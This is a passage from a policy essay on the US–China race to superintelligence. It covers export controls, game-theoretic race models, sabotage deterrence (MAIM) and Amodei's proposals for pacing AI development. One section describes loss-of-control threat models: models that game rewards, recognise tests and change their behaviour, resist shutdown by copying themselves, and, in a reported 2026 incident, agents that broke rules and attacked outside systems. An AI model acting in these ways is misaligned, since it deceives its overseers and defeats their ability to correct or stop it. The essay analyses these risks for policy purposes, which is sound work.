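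The essay recommends early warning systems, emergency plans and firm safety limits, but it leaves industry room to experiment and doesn't call for slower development either. It suggests that countries begin cooperating on uncontroversial subjects such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. Such cooperation might build some trust, but it wouldn't reveal whether the US or China was secretly training a dangerous model.

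Other Chinese statements are less alarmed. In September, when American researchers were warning of human extinction, China dismissed what it considered "fearmongering", according to The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026). Its columnist, Catherine Thorbecke, thinks Beijing's more immediate worry is that people will use AI to tear society apart. Also in September, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote about the danger of American models such as Mythos to China's infrastructure. He was concerned that a rival would use a powerful AI against China, which gives China a reason to want its own.

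The Qiushi essay is therefore modest evidence for the trust dilemma. It weakens the claim that Chinese officials can't conceive of losing control, and the Party probably wouldn't have published it if it wanted its members to see superintelligence only as a prize. But a government that hoped its rival would slow down might publish the same essay. Something harder to fake, such as an offer to let foreign inspectors into a Chinese data centre, would be more convincing evidence.

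### If superintelligence came into view

Sullivan and Feldman think that if the United States reached superintelligence first, China "would likely flip into racing mode overnight". Any government that believed its independence was at stake would probably do the same. China could also start racing earlier, if Beijing became convinced that American companies were close.

But this version of the inevitability claim is a weaker argument for racing than it seems, because if China will start racing only when it sees superintelligence coming, American progress would trigger the race and an American slowdown would postpone it. Someone who favours racing can reply that the United States should want China to start late, since China can change its intentions much faster than it can build chip factories. By the time it began, it might be unable to catch up.

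Katzke and Futerman's argument about war applies most strongly here. A country that starts late and can't catch up may decide to stop the leader by other means. Triolo argues, for example, that if Beijing thought American companies were using chips made in Taiwan to approach AGI, it might take action against Taiwan that it would not otherwise have considered. Rendall and colleagues are less sure that governments would risk war with a nuclear power over a technology they hardly believed in. They think governments would be much more likely to take that risk if there were clear evidence of an intelligence explosion.

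The events of 2026 were a partial test of how Beijing would respond. American companies announced models with alarming hacking abilities and said that AI was helping to build its successors. The visible Chinese response included security warnings, more work on AI legislation and a continued effort to replace American chips, but not the crash programme Sullivan and Feldman have in mind. However, Beijing may not yet believe that superintelligence is near, so its behaviour in 2026 is a poor guide to what it would do once it believed this.

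### Whether export controls feed the race

In what political scientists call a "security dilemma", one country's defensive measure looks like a threat to another, which responds with measures that look threatening in turn. Both may end up less safe although neither wanted a conflict. American officials describe the chip controls as a way to keep dangerous technology from a rival's army, but officials in Beijing may see them as an attempt to keep China permanently weaker.

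American advocates of the controls have made the second reading easy. Aschenbrenner and others have written publicly that the country with the best AI could overpower everyone else. Kaiser Kuo, who hosts a podcast about China, says in The Big Picture's *Chips, spies and a lame duck* that Chinese analysts fully understand the hawks' argument that democracies must get self-improving AI first and leave China far behind. If Washington withholds chips for that reason, the controls give Beijing evidence that superintelligence is worth racing for.

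The controls could also make restraint harder to negotiate. The Qiushi essay says "individual countries" have repeatedly imposed unilateral export controls, and blames this for declining trust and the lack of progress on military AI and joint risk assessment. China has an obvious interest in saying so, but joint restraint in a trust dilemma depends on what each side expects of the other, and a government that thinks its rival wants to keep it weak will not expect that rival to show restraint. Triolo would loosen controls on chips used to run models, as a confidence-building measure.

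There is good evidence that export controls have made China more determined to make its own chips, but much less evidence that they have started a race to superintelligence. Almost three years after the first broad controls, Beijing's flagship AI policy, AI+, was about adopting AI. That would be a surprising response if the controls had convinced Chinese leaders that superintelligence would decide the contest.

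Defenders of the controls reply that China's push for its own chips began before the controls, and that Beijing's response to the H200 offer suggests loosening them does little to slow that push. The offer was a fair test of whether a single concession would calm the rivalry, but it doesn't show whether China would have behaved differently if the controls had never existed.

More importantly, controls reduce China's ability to race even if they increase its desire to. Suppose China would have devoted 40 percent of its compute to frontier development without controls. If controls halve its compute but frighten it into raising that share to 60 percent, frontier development gets only 30 percent of the original compute. The controls backfire in this example only if the share rises above 80 percent. Over a longer period, they could also backfire by helping China's chip industry mature sooner.

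Defenders also hope that a country with little chance of winning will be more willing to make a deal. The payoff tables support this, but the likely winner also has less reason to agree. Suppose controls raise the American chance of winning a two-sided race from 50 to 90 percent. With a 10 percent risk of disaster, the race is now worth 0.9 points to China and 8.1 to the United States, compared with 6 each for joint restraint. China would accept a deal, but the United States would rather race.

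Washington would prefer joint restraint only if it thought the risk of disaster was above one in three. A longer US lead therefore makes China more willing to negotiate but gives the United States less reason to do so. Amodei wants the lead to be as large as possible so that American companies have room to slow down. Qian fears that "get ahead first" will instead become a permanent argument against slowing down. In this example it does, unless Washington is very worried about disaster.

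## Whether it matters who wins

The case for racing assumes that an American superintelligence would be much better than a Chinese one. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence made with anything like today's methods would escape its makers' control and kill everyone. If they are right, it doesn't matter which country builds it first, and the only good outcome is that nobody does.

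Rendall and colleagues see three dangers in a race: an American defeat, a war with China, and loss of control. They consider loss of control potentially far worse than the other two because both countries could lose everything, though they don't think extinction is certain.

### How people could lose control of an AI

Developers can't write a goal directly into a modern model. They reward it for good behaviour during training, but the reward only approximates what they want, and capable models often find unintended ways to earn it. Rendall and colleagues cite investigations of a 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents as evidence that models already knowingly break rules to earn reward. Even a model that behaves perfectly in training may have the wrong goal, because many goals can produce the same behaviour in training and different behaviour only in new situations. Tests may not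 reveal the problem, since frontier models can often recognise a test and sometimes adjust their behaviour.

A superintelligence with a wrong goal is dangerous because power, resources and survival are useful for almost any purpose. It might harm people without hating them, by taking resources they need, much as engineers who flood a valley for a dam kill the ants there without malice. It would also have a reason to stop anyone from switching it off, perhaps by copying itself across the internet or persuading its operators to leave it on.

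In a 2023 survey, 40 percent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Rose Hadshar, who reviewed the evidence that year, found it hard to be extremely confident either that such AI posed a large risk to humanity's survival or that it posed none. These are opinions about a technology that doesn't exist yet. They justify taking loss of control seriously, but they are far from the near-certainty that Yudkowsky and Soares express.

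### Why haste would raise the risk

A race leaves less time to solve these problems and draws people and money away from safety research. It also encourages secrecy, which makes public debate and cooperation with the rival harder. The least cautious developer may determine the outcome for everyone. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 count of 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several controlled by people who dismissed safety concerns.

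Supporters of racing reply that safety research depends on progress at the frontier, because researchers need advanced models to study and can use them as assistants. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, answer that if racing doubles the speed of development, new models replace old ones in half the time, so researchers have half as long to study each generation or use it for safety work. They also point out that much safety research consists of testing models for dangerous abilities, which is of little use if competition prevents a developer from stopping when a test goes badly.

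They go further than the triple-risk paper in arguing that a country could solve the alignment problem, meaning that its AI reliably did what its makers intended, and still face catastrophe. Besides a takeover by AI with the wrong goals, they list:

- a small group that uses obedient AI to seize power
- a preventive war
- a series of disruptions that together bring down society
- a gradual transfer of decisions to AI, until people no longer control their own institutions

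If each of the five catastrophes had an independent 5 percent chance, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 percent. Solving alignment would reduce it only to about 19 percent. The 5 percent is made up, and the risks aren't fully independent. For instance, an AI that obeys its owner is less likely to take over but more useful to a would-be dictator. The list only partly supports the idea that the winner doesn't matter, since the danger of a seizure of power depends on who controls the AI and what laws and institutions constrain them.

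Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also question how much the winner would gain. A lead of one AI generation may not be enough to dominate a rival, and a country might need a lead of 15. An intelligence explosion is the most plausible way to get that far ahead so quickly, but people are also most likely to lose control of AI during one.

### A model of the trade-off between speed and safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) expresses part of this argument mathematically. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for every precaution. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works safely with probability equal to the winner's *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, regardless of the other teams' precautions.

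Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. A team doesn't care who wins when enmity is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when enmity is 1.

Take two teams that know each other's capability, with the leader ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake it by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. The follower would then succeed with a probability of about *s* − Δ, so that is what overtaking is worth to it. Staying behind is worth *s* × (1 − *e*), because the leader succeeds with probability *s*. Overtaking is the better choice whenever *s* is greater than Δ ÷ *e*. To stay in front, the leader therefore has to lower its safety to

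*s* = Δ ÷ *e*

unless its lead is long enough for every precaution, in which case *s* is 1.

If taking every precaution would delay a project by a year, Δ is the lead in months divided by 12.

| Lead | Chance of disaster at full enmity (*e* = 1) | Chance of disaster at half enmity (*e* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 92% | 83% |
| 3 months | 75% | 50% |
| 7 months | 42% | 0% |
| 10 months | 17% | 0% |
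| 12 months | 0% | 0% |

The one-year delay is invented, so only the pattern matters. Whichever country is ahead, a close race is very dangerous and a long lead is safe. This gives some support to chip restrictions, which might lengthen the American lead from seven months to ten, but they might also increase enmity. With a seven-month lead and an enmity of 0.6, the chance of disaster is 3 percent. If restrictions lengthened the lead to ten months but raised enmity to 1, it would rise to 17 percent.

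More competitors usually make disaster more likely. In one version of the model, with full enmity and large differences in capability, going from two teams to five raises the average chance of disaster from 42 to 67 percent. More surprisingly, the risk also usually rises when teams know more about one another. With two teams in the same version, the chance is 42 percent if both know each other's capability, 33 percent if each knows only its own, and zero if neither knows even that. A team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners, while a team that doesn't know either side's capability can't tell whether cutting them would help.

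Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a different conclusion about secrecy because the two firms in their model can keep adjusting their speed. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, and a disaster becomes possible once the more advanced firm gets ahead of it. Both firms race if the danger is small and pace themselves if it is large, while in between either outcome is stable. Hidden progress makes pacing harder to sustain, because a firm that starts racing can build a bigger lead before its rival notices. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to the United States and China. Governments can respond to each other over several years, so this model is probably the better guide to whether openness would help.

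The same three zones appear in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026). If players in its game must commit to always developing safely or always developing unsafely, unsafe development is the only stable outcome when the maximum risk of disaster is below about 52 percent, and safe development is the only stable outcome when that risk is above about 92 percent.

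*Racing to the Precipice* assumes that a team taking every precaution faces no risk, which is a weakness when judging a race to superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares would say that nobody knows what those precautions are. If they are right, even a very long lead would help only if the leader used it to find out, or chose not to build the AI.

### When acceleration is worth the risk

An example with invented numbers can show how much it has to matter who wins before acceleration makes sense. In it, acceleration raises the chance that the United States is first from 70 to 80 percent and the chance of disaster from 10 to 20 percent, whoever is first. A safe American win scores 1, a disaster scores 0, and a safe Chinese win scores *v*, which corresponds to 1 − *e* in the race model.

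Acceleration: 0.8 × (0.8 + 0.2*v*) = 0.64 + 0.16*v*

Restraint: 0.9 × (0.7 + 0.3*v*) = 0.63 + 0.27*v*

Acceleration is better only if 0.01 is greater than 0.11*v*, so *v* has to be below about 0.09. Someone who puts *v* that low would give up a safe Chinese win for a gamble with a 9 percent chance of a safe American win and a 91 percent chance of disaster. Few people would accept that gamble if disaster means human extinction.

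Other inputs give very different answers.

| Chance that the US is first | Chance of disaster | Acceleration is better if *v* is below |
|---|---|---|
| 70% → 80% | 10% → 20% | 0.09 |
| 70% → 80% | 10% → 15% | 0.50 |
| 70% → 80% | 10% → 12% | 0.79 |
| 50% → 80% | 10% → 20% | 0.66 |
| 70% → 75% | 10% → 20% | −0.43 |

In the third row, accelerating is the better option even for someone who thinks a Chinese win is three-quarters as good as an American one, while in the last row holding back is better even for someone who thinks a Chinese win is as bad as a disaster. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, disaster is certain in every row, so both options score zero whatever the value of *v*.

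People disagree sharply about *v*. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, in an essay that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote, called Chinese dominance of AI the technology's "single greatest risk", which suggests a very low value. The physicist Arthur Compton took the opposite view when discussing whether the first atomic test might burn up the atmosphere. He said, in remarks that Katzke and Futerman quote, that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind".

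But the table suggests that the dispute over *v* often matters less than how much acceleration adds to the risk of disaster. The results in the first three rows differ only because acceleration adds two, five or ten percentage points to that risk. Nobody has measured this increase, and people on both sides tend to argue about China instead.

### Being overtaken, or provoking a war

The United States might also lose a race that it started. Rendall and colleagues warn that a competitor willing to ignore safety might build superintelligence first. If China sped up in response and cancelled out the American effort, the chance of an American win would stay at 70 percent while the chance of disaster rose to 20 percent. Acceleration would then be worse than not accelerating for every *v* between 0 and 1.

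They also fear that a race would lead to war, because it would speed up military AI and shorten the time leaders have to decide in a crisis. A country that feared losing its nuclear forces in a surprise attack might let AI decide when to launch them. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating that decision, and doing so might appeal most to a weaker country that is losing ground.

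AI also makes it harder to judge who is stronger. A government can't measure the abilities of a rival's secret model the way it can count missiles and aircraft, and it may not know that the rival has hacked it. Two countries could therefore go to war because both expected to win. A race would also make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

Some invented numbers show how strong a losing rival's motive to attack first could be. Imagine that Beijing believes a sabotage attack has a 60 percent chance of stopping an American project if it doesn't lead to nuclear war, and a 10 percent chance of leading to one. Imagine too that it considers nuclear war and permanent subjugation equally bad. If *p* is the chance that the project would otherwise end in China's subjugation, attacking carries a risk of

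0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4 × *p*

and waiting carries a risk of *p*. Attacking is the less risky choice once *p* is above about 16 percent. At 50 percent, an attack would cut China's risk from 50 to 28 percent.

Confident American predictions of a decisive advantage are therefore themselves dangerous, because they raise Beijing's estimate of *p*. Leaders would probably hesitate much longer than the arithmetic implies, since they know what a nuclear war would do and can only guess at the effects of a superintelligence. But Rendall and colleagues note that the United States did risk nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis.

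### Deterring a race by threatening sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) want to turn this temptation to attack into a system of deterrence. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, under which if one country tries to get sole control of superintelligence, others sabotage its project before it can succeed. Knowing this should deter every country from trying.

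The sabotage could begin with covert interference in training runs and escalate to cyberattacks and physical strikes on data centres. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a similar escalation, which also includes destroying chip supply chains, and suggests that such a standoff may be the default outcome. Countries have often sabotaged one another's military projects.

The name echoes mutual assured destruction, but MAIM threatens to disable a project before it is complete, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They would reserve the most serious threats for fully autonomous AI research, in which huge numbers of AIs design the next generation. They also want rivals to discuss their red lines, allow inspections, and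 avoid protecting their data centres so heavily that sabotage becomes impossible. The last recommendation conflicts with American plans to secure the laboratories against Chinese spies.

Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation doubts that the threat is credible. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He adds that intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war, and that there is no obvious point at which to attack. Two governments watching for a breakthrough could easily misread ambiguous signs and start a war by mistake. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) also argues that a rival's progress is harder to observe than the proposal assumes. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably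 won’t work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney question whether either country could pull far enough ahead to justify such threats, since the two are only months apart.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most of these dangers come from the race itself, and that governments would be tempted to sabotage each other even if nobody had proposed MAIM. They don't think red lines have to be precise. The United States has never specified exactly which cyberattack on its power grid would bring a military response, and so far no rival has taken the grid down. Another objection is that autonomous research might produce superintelligence in days or weeks, too fast for anyone to react. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections allow months or years.

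MAIM therefore works only if progress is neither too fast nor too slow. If superintelligence arrives within weeks, a rival may not notice in time. If it develops gradually over many years, as Mazarr expects, no single step will be alarming enough to justify an attack. The threat is most useful if the critical stage lasts between several months and a few years. Even then, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect it to delay superintelligence rather than prevent it, because better chips and algorithms will eventually make enormous data centres unnecessary. They think the delay could be valuable but are unsure whether it would be worth the risk of escalation.

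Mazarr wants Washington and Beijing to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while the United States improves its intelligence gathering and keeps investing so that it doesn't fall far behind. He also wants the United States to hide, disperse and defend its data centres so that a surprise attack would fail, which is almost the opposite of leaving them open to sabotage. His model is the Cold War, when each side could retaliate after a first strike and so had less to gain from striking first. But hidden and scattered data centres would be hard to inspect, which would make a later agreement to limit AI development harder to enforce.

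### What accelerationists reply

The example of acceleration and restraint gave both countries the same chance of disaster. Accelerationists can object that a careful leader is safer than a careless one, and that Chinese laboratories take fewer precautions. Suppose the chance of disaster is 40 percent if China is first, but only 10 percent if a restrained United States is. With a 70 percent chance of an American win, the overall chance of disaster is

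0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.19

If acceleration raises the chance of an American win to 80 percent and the risk from American AI to 12 percent, the overall risk falls to about 18 percent. Racing then makes the world slightly safer, so even someone who doesn't care which country wins has a reason to favor it. But if the risk from American AI rises to 20 percent, the overall risk rises to 24 percent. Racing breaks even when the risk from American AI is just under 14 percent.

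So the reply is sound if the United States can hurry and still be nearly as careful as before. That is difficult, because hurrying makes developers less careful. Aschenbrenner answers that a long lead leaves room for caution. Rendall and colleagues object that his plan assumes China won't attack first and that Washington will make safety a priority once it is ahead. They see little sign of that priority in the Trump administration, which has announced that it wants "global AI dominance" but shown little concern for whether a superintelligence would be under control.

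A different reply is that restraint by one side lowers the risk only if the other side also slows down. Fudenberg and Koh attribute versions of this argument to the investor Marc Andreessen, Aschenbrenner and the economist Tyler Cowen. The argument is correct for the country that is behind. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger depends on the more advanced competitor, so if China alone slowed down, the US would keep advancing and the risk would be unchanged.

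Because the United States is in the lead, the argument against slowing down alone is a good one against a long slowdown but not against a short one. If the United States paused with a seven-month lead, nobody would push the frontier forward until China caught up. Existing models could still cause harm, but safety researchers would have about seven months to improve their methods, or longer if Chinese laboratories progressed more slowly without new American models to copy. After that, China would set the pace, and a continued American pause would do little unless China joined it.

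Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race. They think such certainty is unrealistic, because a country that holds back gives its rival less reason to hurry and can still use diplomacy or deterrence. Their claim that racing is in nobody's interest depends on the rival not being certain to race. An accelerationist who is convinced that nothing can stop Beijing from racing could accept almost everything they write about the dangers of AI and still want to race.

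### Helping a rival to be careful

If an uncontrolled Chinese AI would be a disaster for Americans too, the United States has an interest in making Chinese AI safer even while the two countries compete. In the last example, cutting the risk of Chinese AI from 40 to 20 percent would lower the overall chance of disaster under restraint from 19 to 13 percent, even if each country's chance of winning stayed the same.

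Rendall and colleagues therefore recommend that Washington share what it learns about controlling AI, as it did during the Cold War when it gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. They also recommend bringing Chinese experts into existing international forums on AI safety and starting joint research. They want more study of whether developers can favour kinds of AI that help defenders more than attackers.

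They are less hopeful about an international agency or a global monopoly on advanced AI research. Similar plans for atomic energy failed after the Second World War, and these would face some of the same obstacles. Joint research on safety would require much less from either government, and it could succeed even if talks on limiting AI development failed.

Sharing safety research is riskier than the comparison with nuclear locks suggests. A method that makes AI reliably obedient also makes it more useful to an army or a secret police force, whereas a lock on a warhead doesn't make the warhead more powerful. For someone who fears uncontrolled AI most, the benefit of sharing outweighs this risk, but someone who thinks a permanent Chinese dictatorship would be almost as bad as extinction might prefer to keep the best methods secret.

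## Restricting China while slowing down at home

Someone can take the dangers of haste seriously and still want to keep advanced chips from China. On this view, the American lead is a safety margin, and holding China back lengthens it so that the US can use some of it to proceed more cautiously at home. A country that is six months ahead can take three months to test its models and study what goes wrong with them and still be ahead afterwards, while a country that is only two weeks ahead would lose its lead.

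Dario Amodei expressed part of this position at Davos in January 2026. He said the United States couldn't slow down because it had "geopolitical adversaries building the same technology at a similar pace", according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Challenges Jensen Huang’s Vision of Global A.I. Integration* (2026). He also attacked the easing of chip exports, partly because it left companies less time to understand what they were building. The two remarks imply that the United States could slow down if China were further behind.

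In May, Anthropic argued that if Chinese laboratories are close behind, companies in both countries will feel pressure to release models without proper precautions, and governments will hesitate to regulate for fear of losing ground. The 2013 model of close races gives much the same result. Anthropic wanted a lead of 12 to 24 months, which it thought would also give Washington more influence over AI safety in China. But it didn't propose that anyone slow down, and all its recommendations were about strengthening the American position.

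### Why Amodei changed his mind

In late July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues responded that they wanted to extend the US lead over China to gain time and bargaining power. They weren't sure the benefits of pacing outweighed its downsides, so they proposed preparing for a slowdown without committing to one.

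Amodei committed himself to slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September. Recursive self-improvement and the attack by OpenAI's agents on outside computer systems had convinced him. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents with similar faults could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

In 2023, Amodei saw little sense in a slowdown because he didn't know what researchers would do with the extra time. Models then were too weak to deceive anyone or hack anything, so studying them to learn about dangerous AI was like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. The models of 2026 misbehave in ways researchers can learn from. Amodei now thinks an extra year or two of alignment work, before models reach critical levels of ability, could greatly reduce the risk.

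His plan has three steps, which needn't happen in order. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators access like an employee's, so they could inspect its training methods as well as its finished models. Some banks already have resident government supervisors in a similar role. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. They would need government support to do this, because competition law restricts such agreements between rivals. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

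*AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) describes the agreements Amodei has in mind with China. The easiest would prohibit certain dangerous uses of AI, and harder ones might limit the speed of recursive self-improvement. He would accept only a deal that inspectors could verify thoroughly, or one so limited that cheating would bring no existential military advantage.

Meanwhile, Amodei would hold China back. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, quotes his demand that Washington "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China". He also wants action against smuggling, remote access, theft of weights and unauthorised distillation. Amodei thinks these measures could widen the lead over China in the next three to five years. In a passage quoted by Qian, he writes that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead, because beyond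 that Chinese projects would pull ahead.

This creates a difficulty the essay doesn't resolve. The year or two that Amodei would like is two to four times the current lead, which IFP puts at 6.5 months. Either the lead has to grow a great deal first, or China has to slow down too.

### A waiting period for new models

Amodei published a sequel on 30 November, with five principles for a law that would apply only to frontier companies. The companies would have to assess risks before training a new model or using it internally, undergo outside testing, and let evaluators work inside the company. Regulators could block a model if its safeguards were inadequate for its abilities.

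The most specific proposal would limit the speed of AI self-improvement. For an initial 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a much more capable new model to help build later frontier models, though it could use the model for safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. The wait would give human researchers time to study the model before using it to help design its successor.

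Anthropic is trying out a 14-day version. It has also postponed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continues, so neither measure is a complete stop.

A law would also need to define "much more capable". On ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, Nathan Lambert, who writes about AI models, argued that nobody can measure the frontier. A company might also avoid the wait by making several small improvements, none large enough to trigger it.

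### How many waits a lead can pay for

If a 90-day wait stopped American progress completely while China carried on as before, it would use up 45 percent of a 6.5-month lead (about 198 days). Two waits would leave 18 days, and a third would put China ahead.

| Lead | Share used by one 90-day wait | 90-day waits before China catches up | 60-day waits before China catches up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.5 months | 45% | 2 | 3 |
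| 12 months | 25% | 4 | 6 |
| 24 months | 12% | 8 | 12 |

Well-enforced chip rules, which might add two to five months, would raise the number of full 90-day waits from two to three at best.

Repeated waits would use up the American lead unless something rebuilt it. If two models a year each triggered a 90-day wait, American companies would make no progress for almost half the year, and the lead would last only if Chinese progress also fell to about half its usual speed. One wait a year would be easier to sustain. By the rule of thumb used earlier, each doubling of the ratio of American to Chinese compute adds 3.25 months of lead, slightly more than a 90-day wait takes away. The United States could therefore wait once a year without shrinking its lead, as long as its compute advantage doubled every year. Huawei's projected decline relative to Nvidia would amount to one such doubling in 2027,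 but China gets much of its compute from other sources.

These sums exaggerate the cost, because researchers can keep working on the next model with the help of the old one. If the new model would make research *g* times as fast, a 90-day wait delays its successor by

90 × (1 − 1/*g*) days

If the new model would make research 30 percent faster, each wait delays research by only 21 days, and a 6.5-month lead is long enough for nine waits. If it would make research ten times as fast, each wait causes an 81-day delay, and the lead is long enough for two. Waiting therefore uses up little of the lead while AI adds little to research, but much more once self-improvement takes off, which is when Amodei most wants to wait.

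If the US slowed down, China would probably slow down somewhat too, because its labs learn so much from American models. ChinaTalk argues that if American companies waited an extra six months to release their models, Chinese labs would lose about six months of new models to learn from, and the gap might hardly change.

Amodei's wait doesn't have this effect by itself, because it restricts only what a company does with a model internally. If the company started selling the model on the first day of the wait, a Chinese laboratory with access through a proxy could use it to improve its own models while the American developer could not. The wait works best with a delayed release, or at least with good defences against distillation.

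The fifth principle could cause a far longer delay than the wait. If regulators blocked a training run until safeguards caught up, the delay would have no fixed limit, and Amodei proposes no specific thresholds.

### Why Scott Alexander's estimate is so much lower

In November 2025 the blogger Scott Alexander estimated that safety rules would reduce the United States' advantage by only 1 to 2 percent. In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, he considered bills that mostly required companies to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test models for dangerous abilities. He guessed that the testing might cost $25 million for a model that cost at least $25 billion to train, or 0.1 percent of the training cost. People at AI laboratories told him that complexity, staff and delay would make the figure about ten times higher, or 1 percent. He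 allowed another 1 percent for the next round of rules, such as outside audits.

A tenfold compute advantage would then shrink to about 9.8. Alexander equates a tenfold advantage with one to two years, so the loss would be three to six days.

His figure is so much smaller than 90 days because the rules he considered mostly use money and staff time, which a company can spend while development continues. A waiting period delays development itself, and a company can't recover that time by spending more. If rules make every training run 2 percent more expensive, the compute ratio falls once and stays there, but each new waiting period shortens the lead further.

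Alexander acknowledged that stricter rules might one day substantially slow American AI. He left a full pause out of his estimate because most people who want one want China to pause too. His argument is a good answer to the claim that any safety regulation will make the US lose the race, but it is little help in judging the downsides of pacing.

His comparison with chip sales is more useful here. He cites an IFP calculation in which large exports to China would cut the American compute advantage to about twofold. By the formula, a fall from tenfold to twofold shortens the lead by 7.5 months, the equivalent of two and a half 90-day waits. It is hard to see how anyone could reject a single wait for fear of losing ground to China and then approve sales on that scale.

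### Rivals at home

A leader can also use its lead to go faster. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that he didn't find Anthropic's talk of a global slowdown genuine and thought Amodei wanted to "keep going full speed ahead". Amodei admits that being ahead accelerates the field.

The postponed training run is some evidence that Anthropic is sincere, since the company loses time against its competitors by waiting. But Anthropic presents its measures as experiments, and other companies aren't obliged to copy them. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

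Competition at home is a bigger problem for this position than anyone's motives. In the sequel, Amodei says that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Export controls remove the pressure to rush that comes from China, but not the pressure that comes from other American companies. Even with a two-year lead over China, Anthropic would still have OpenAI and Google close behind it.

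Only rules that bind every American frontier company can turn the national lead into time for safety work. If Washington tightened the controls now and left the slowdown for later, it would have a longer lead but no assurance that anyone would use it carefully. Such legislation is also far from certain to pass. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that Amodei's proposals got a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

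Some critics think the proposals are too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. A waiting period only delays such a system, so the value of waiting depends on what researchers learn in the meantime.

### Negotiating with a rival while holding it back

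Amodei wants China's cooperation eventually, and the restrictions may make that harder to get. Chinese researchers quoted by Stan accuse Amodei of seeking cooperation and containment at once. In his letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, Falcucci accepts that the controls may be sound but objects to giving them such prominence. He doubts that China will negotiate after Amodei has called it a grave danger, and suggests starting from what both countries stand to lose.

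Bauschard (2026) warns in *The Race to What?* that a large American lead could make Beijing think its chance to act is running out, which would strengthen its motive for a preventive attack. A slowdown should weaken that motive, since a leader that is visibly holding back is less threatening than one that is speeding up. But Beijing can see export controls much more easily than it can see what evaluators are doing inside an American company.

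The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* raises a related objection, based on a model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one of the model's four outcomes, called Subversion, the leader pauses while the country behind races to overtake it. According to the newspaper, Amodei's plan assumes this outcome. In the model, the country behind stops racing when it comes to fear a catastrophe more, and cutting its chip supply doesn't have the same effect. Sharing evidence of dangerous incidents with Beijing might therefore do more for joint restraint than another chip rule, but Amodei's essay covers it in a single sentence.

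Amodei can answer that the restrictions still work if China keeps racing, as long as it doesn't overtake the US. This is a fair defence of a short slowdown but a weaker one of a long slowdown, because the US lead eventually runs out and only an agreement can then extend the slowdown.

The two policies are compatible, at least for modest agreements. In September 2026 the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, while export controls were in force. But a hotline doesn't require either country to give up any progress, so it is weak evidence that Beijing would accept a limit on the speed of AI development from a government that was cutting off its chips.

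### Whether slowing down is a gift to China

In the UnHerd article *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) argues that a country can win the AI race either by owning the open-weight model that everyone else builds on or by reaching superintelligence first. He thinks Anthropic's plan threatens both routes.

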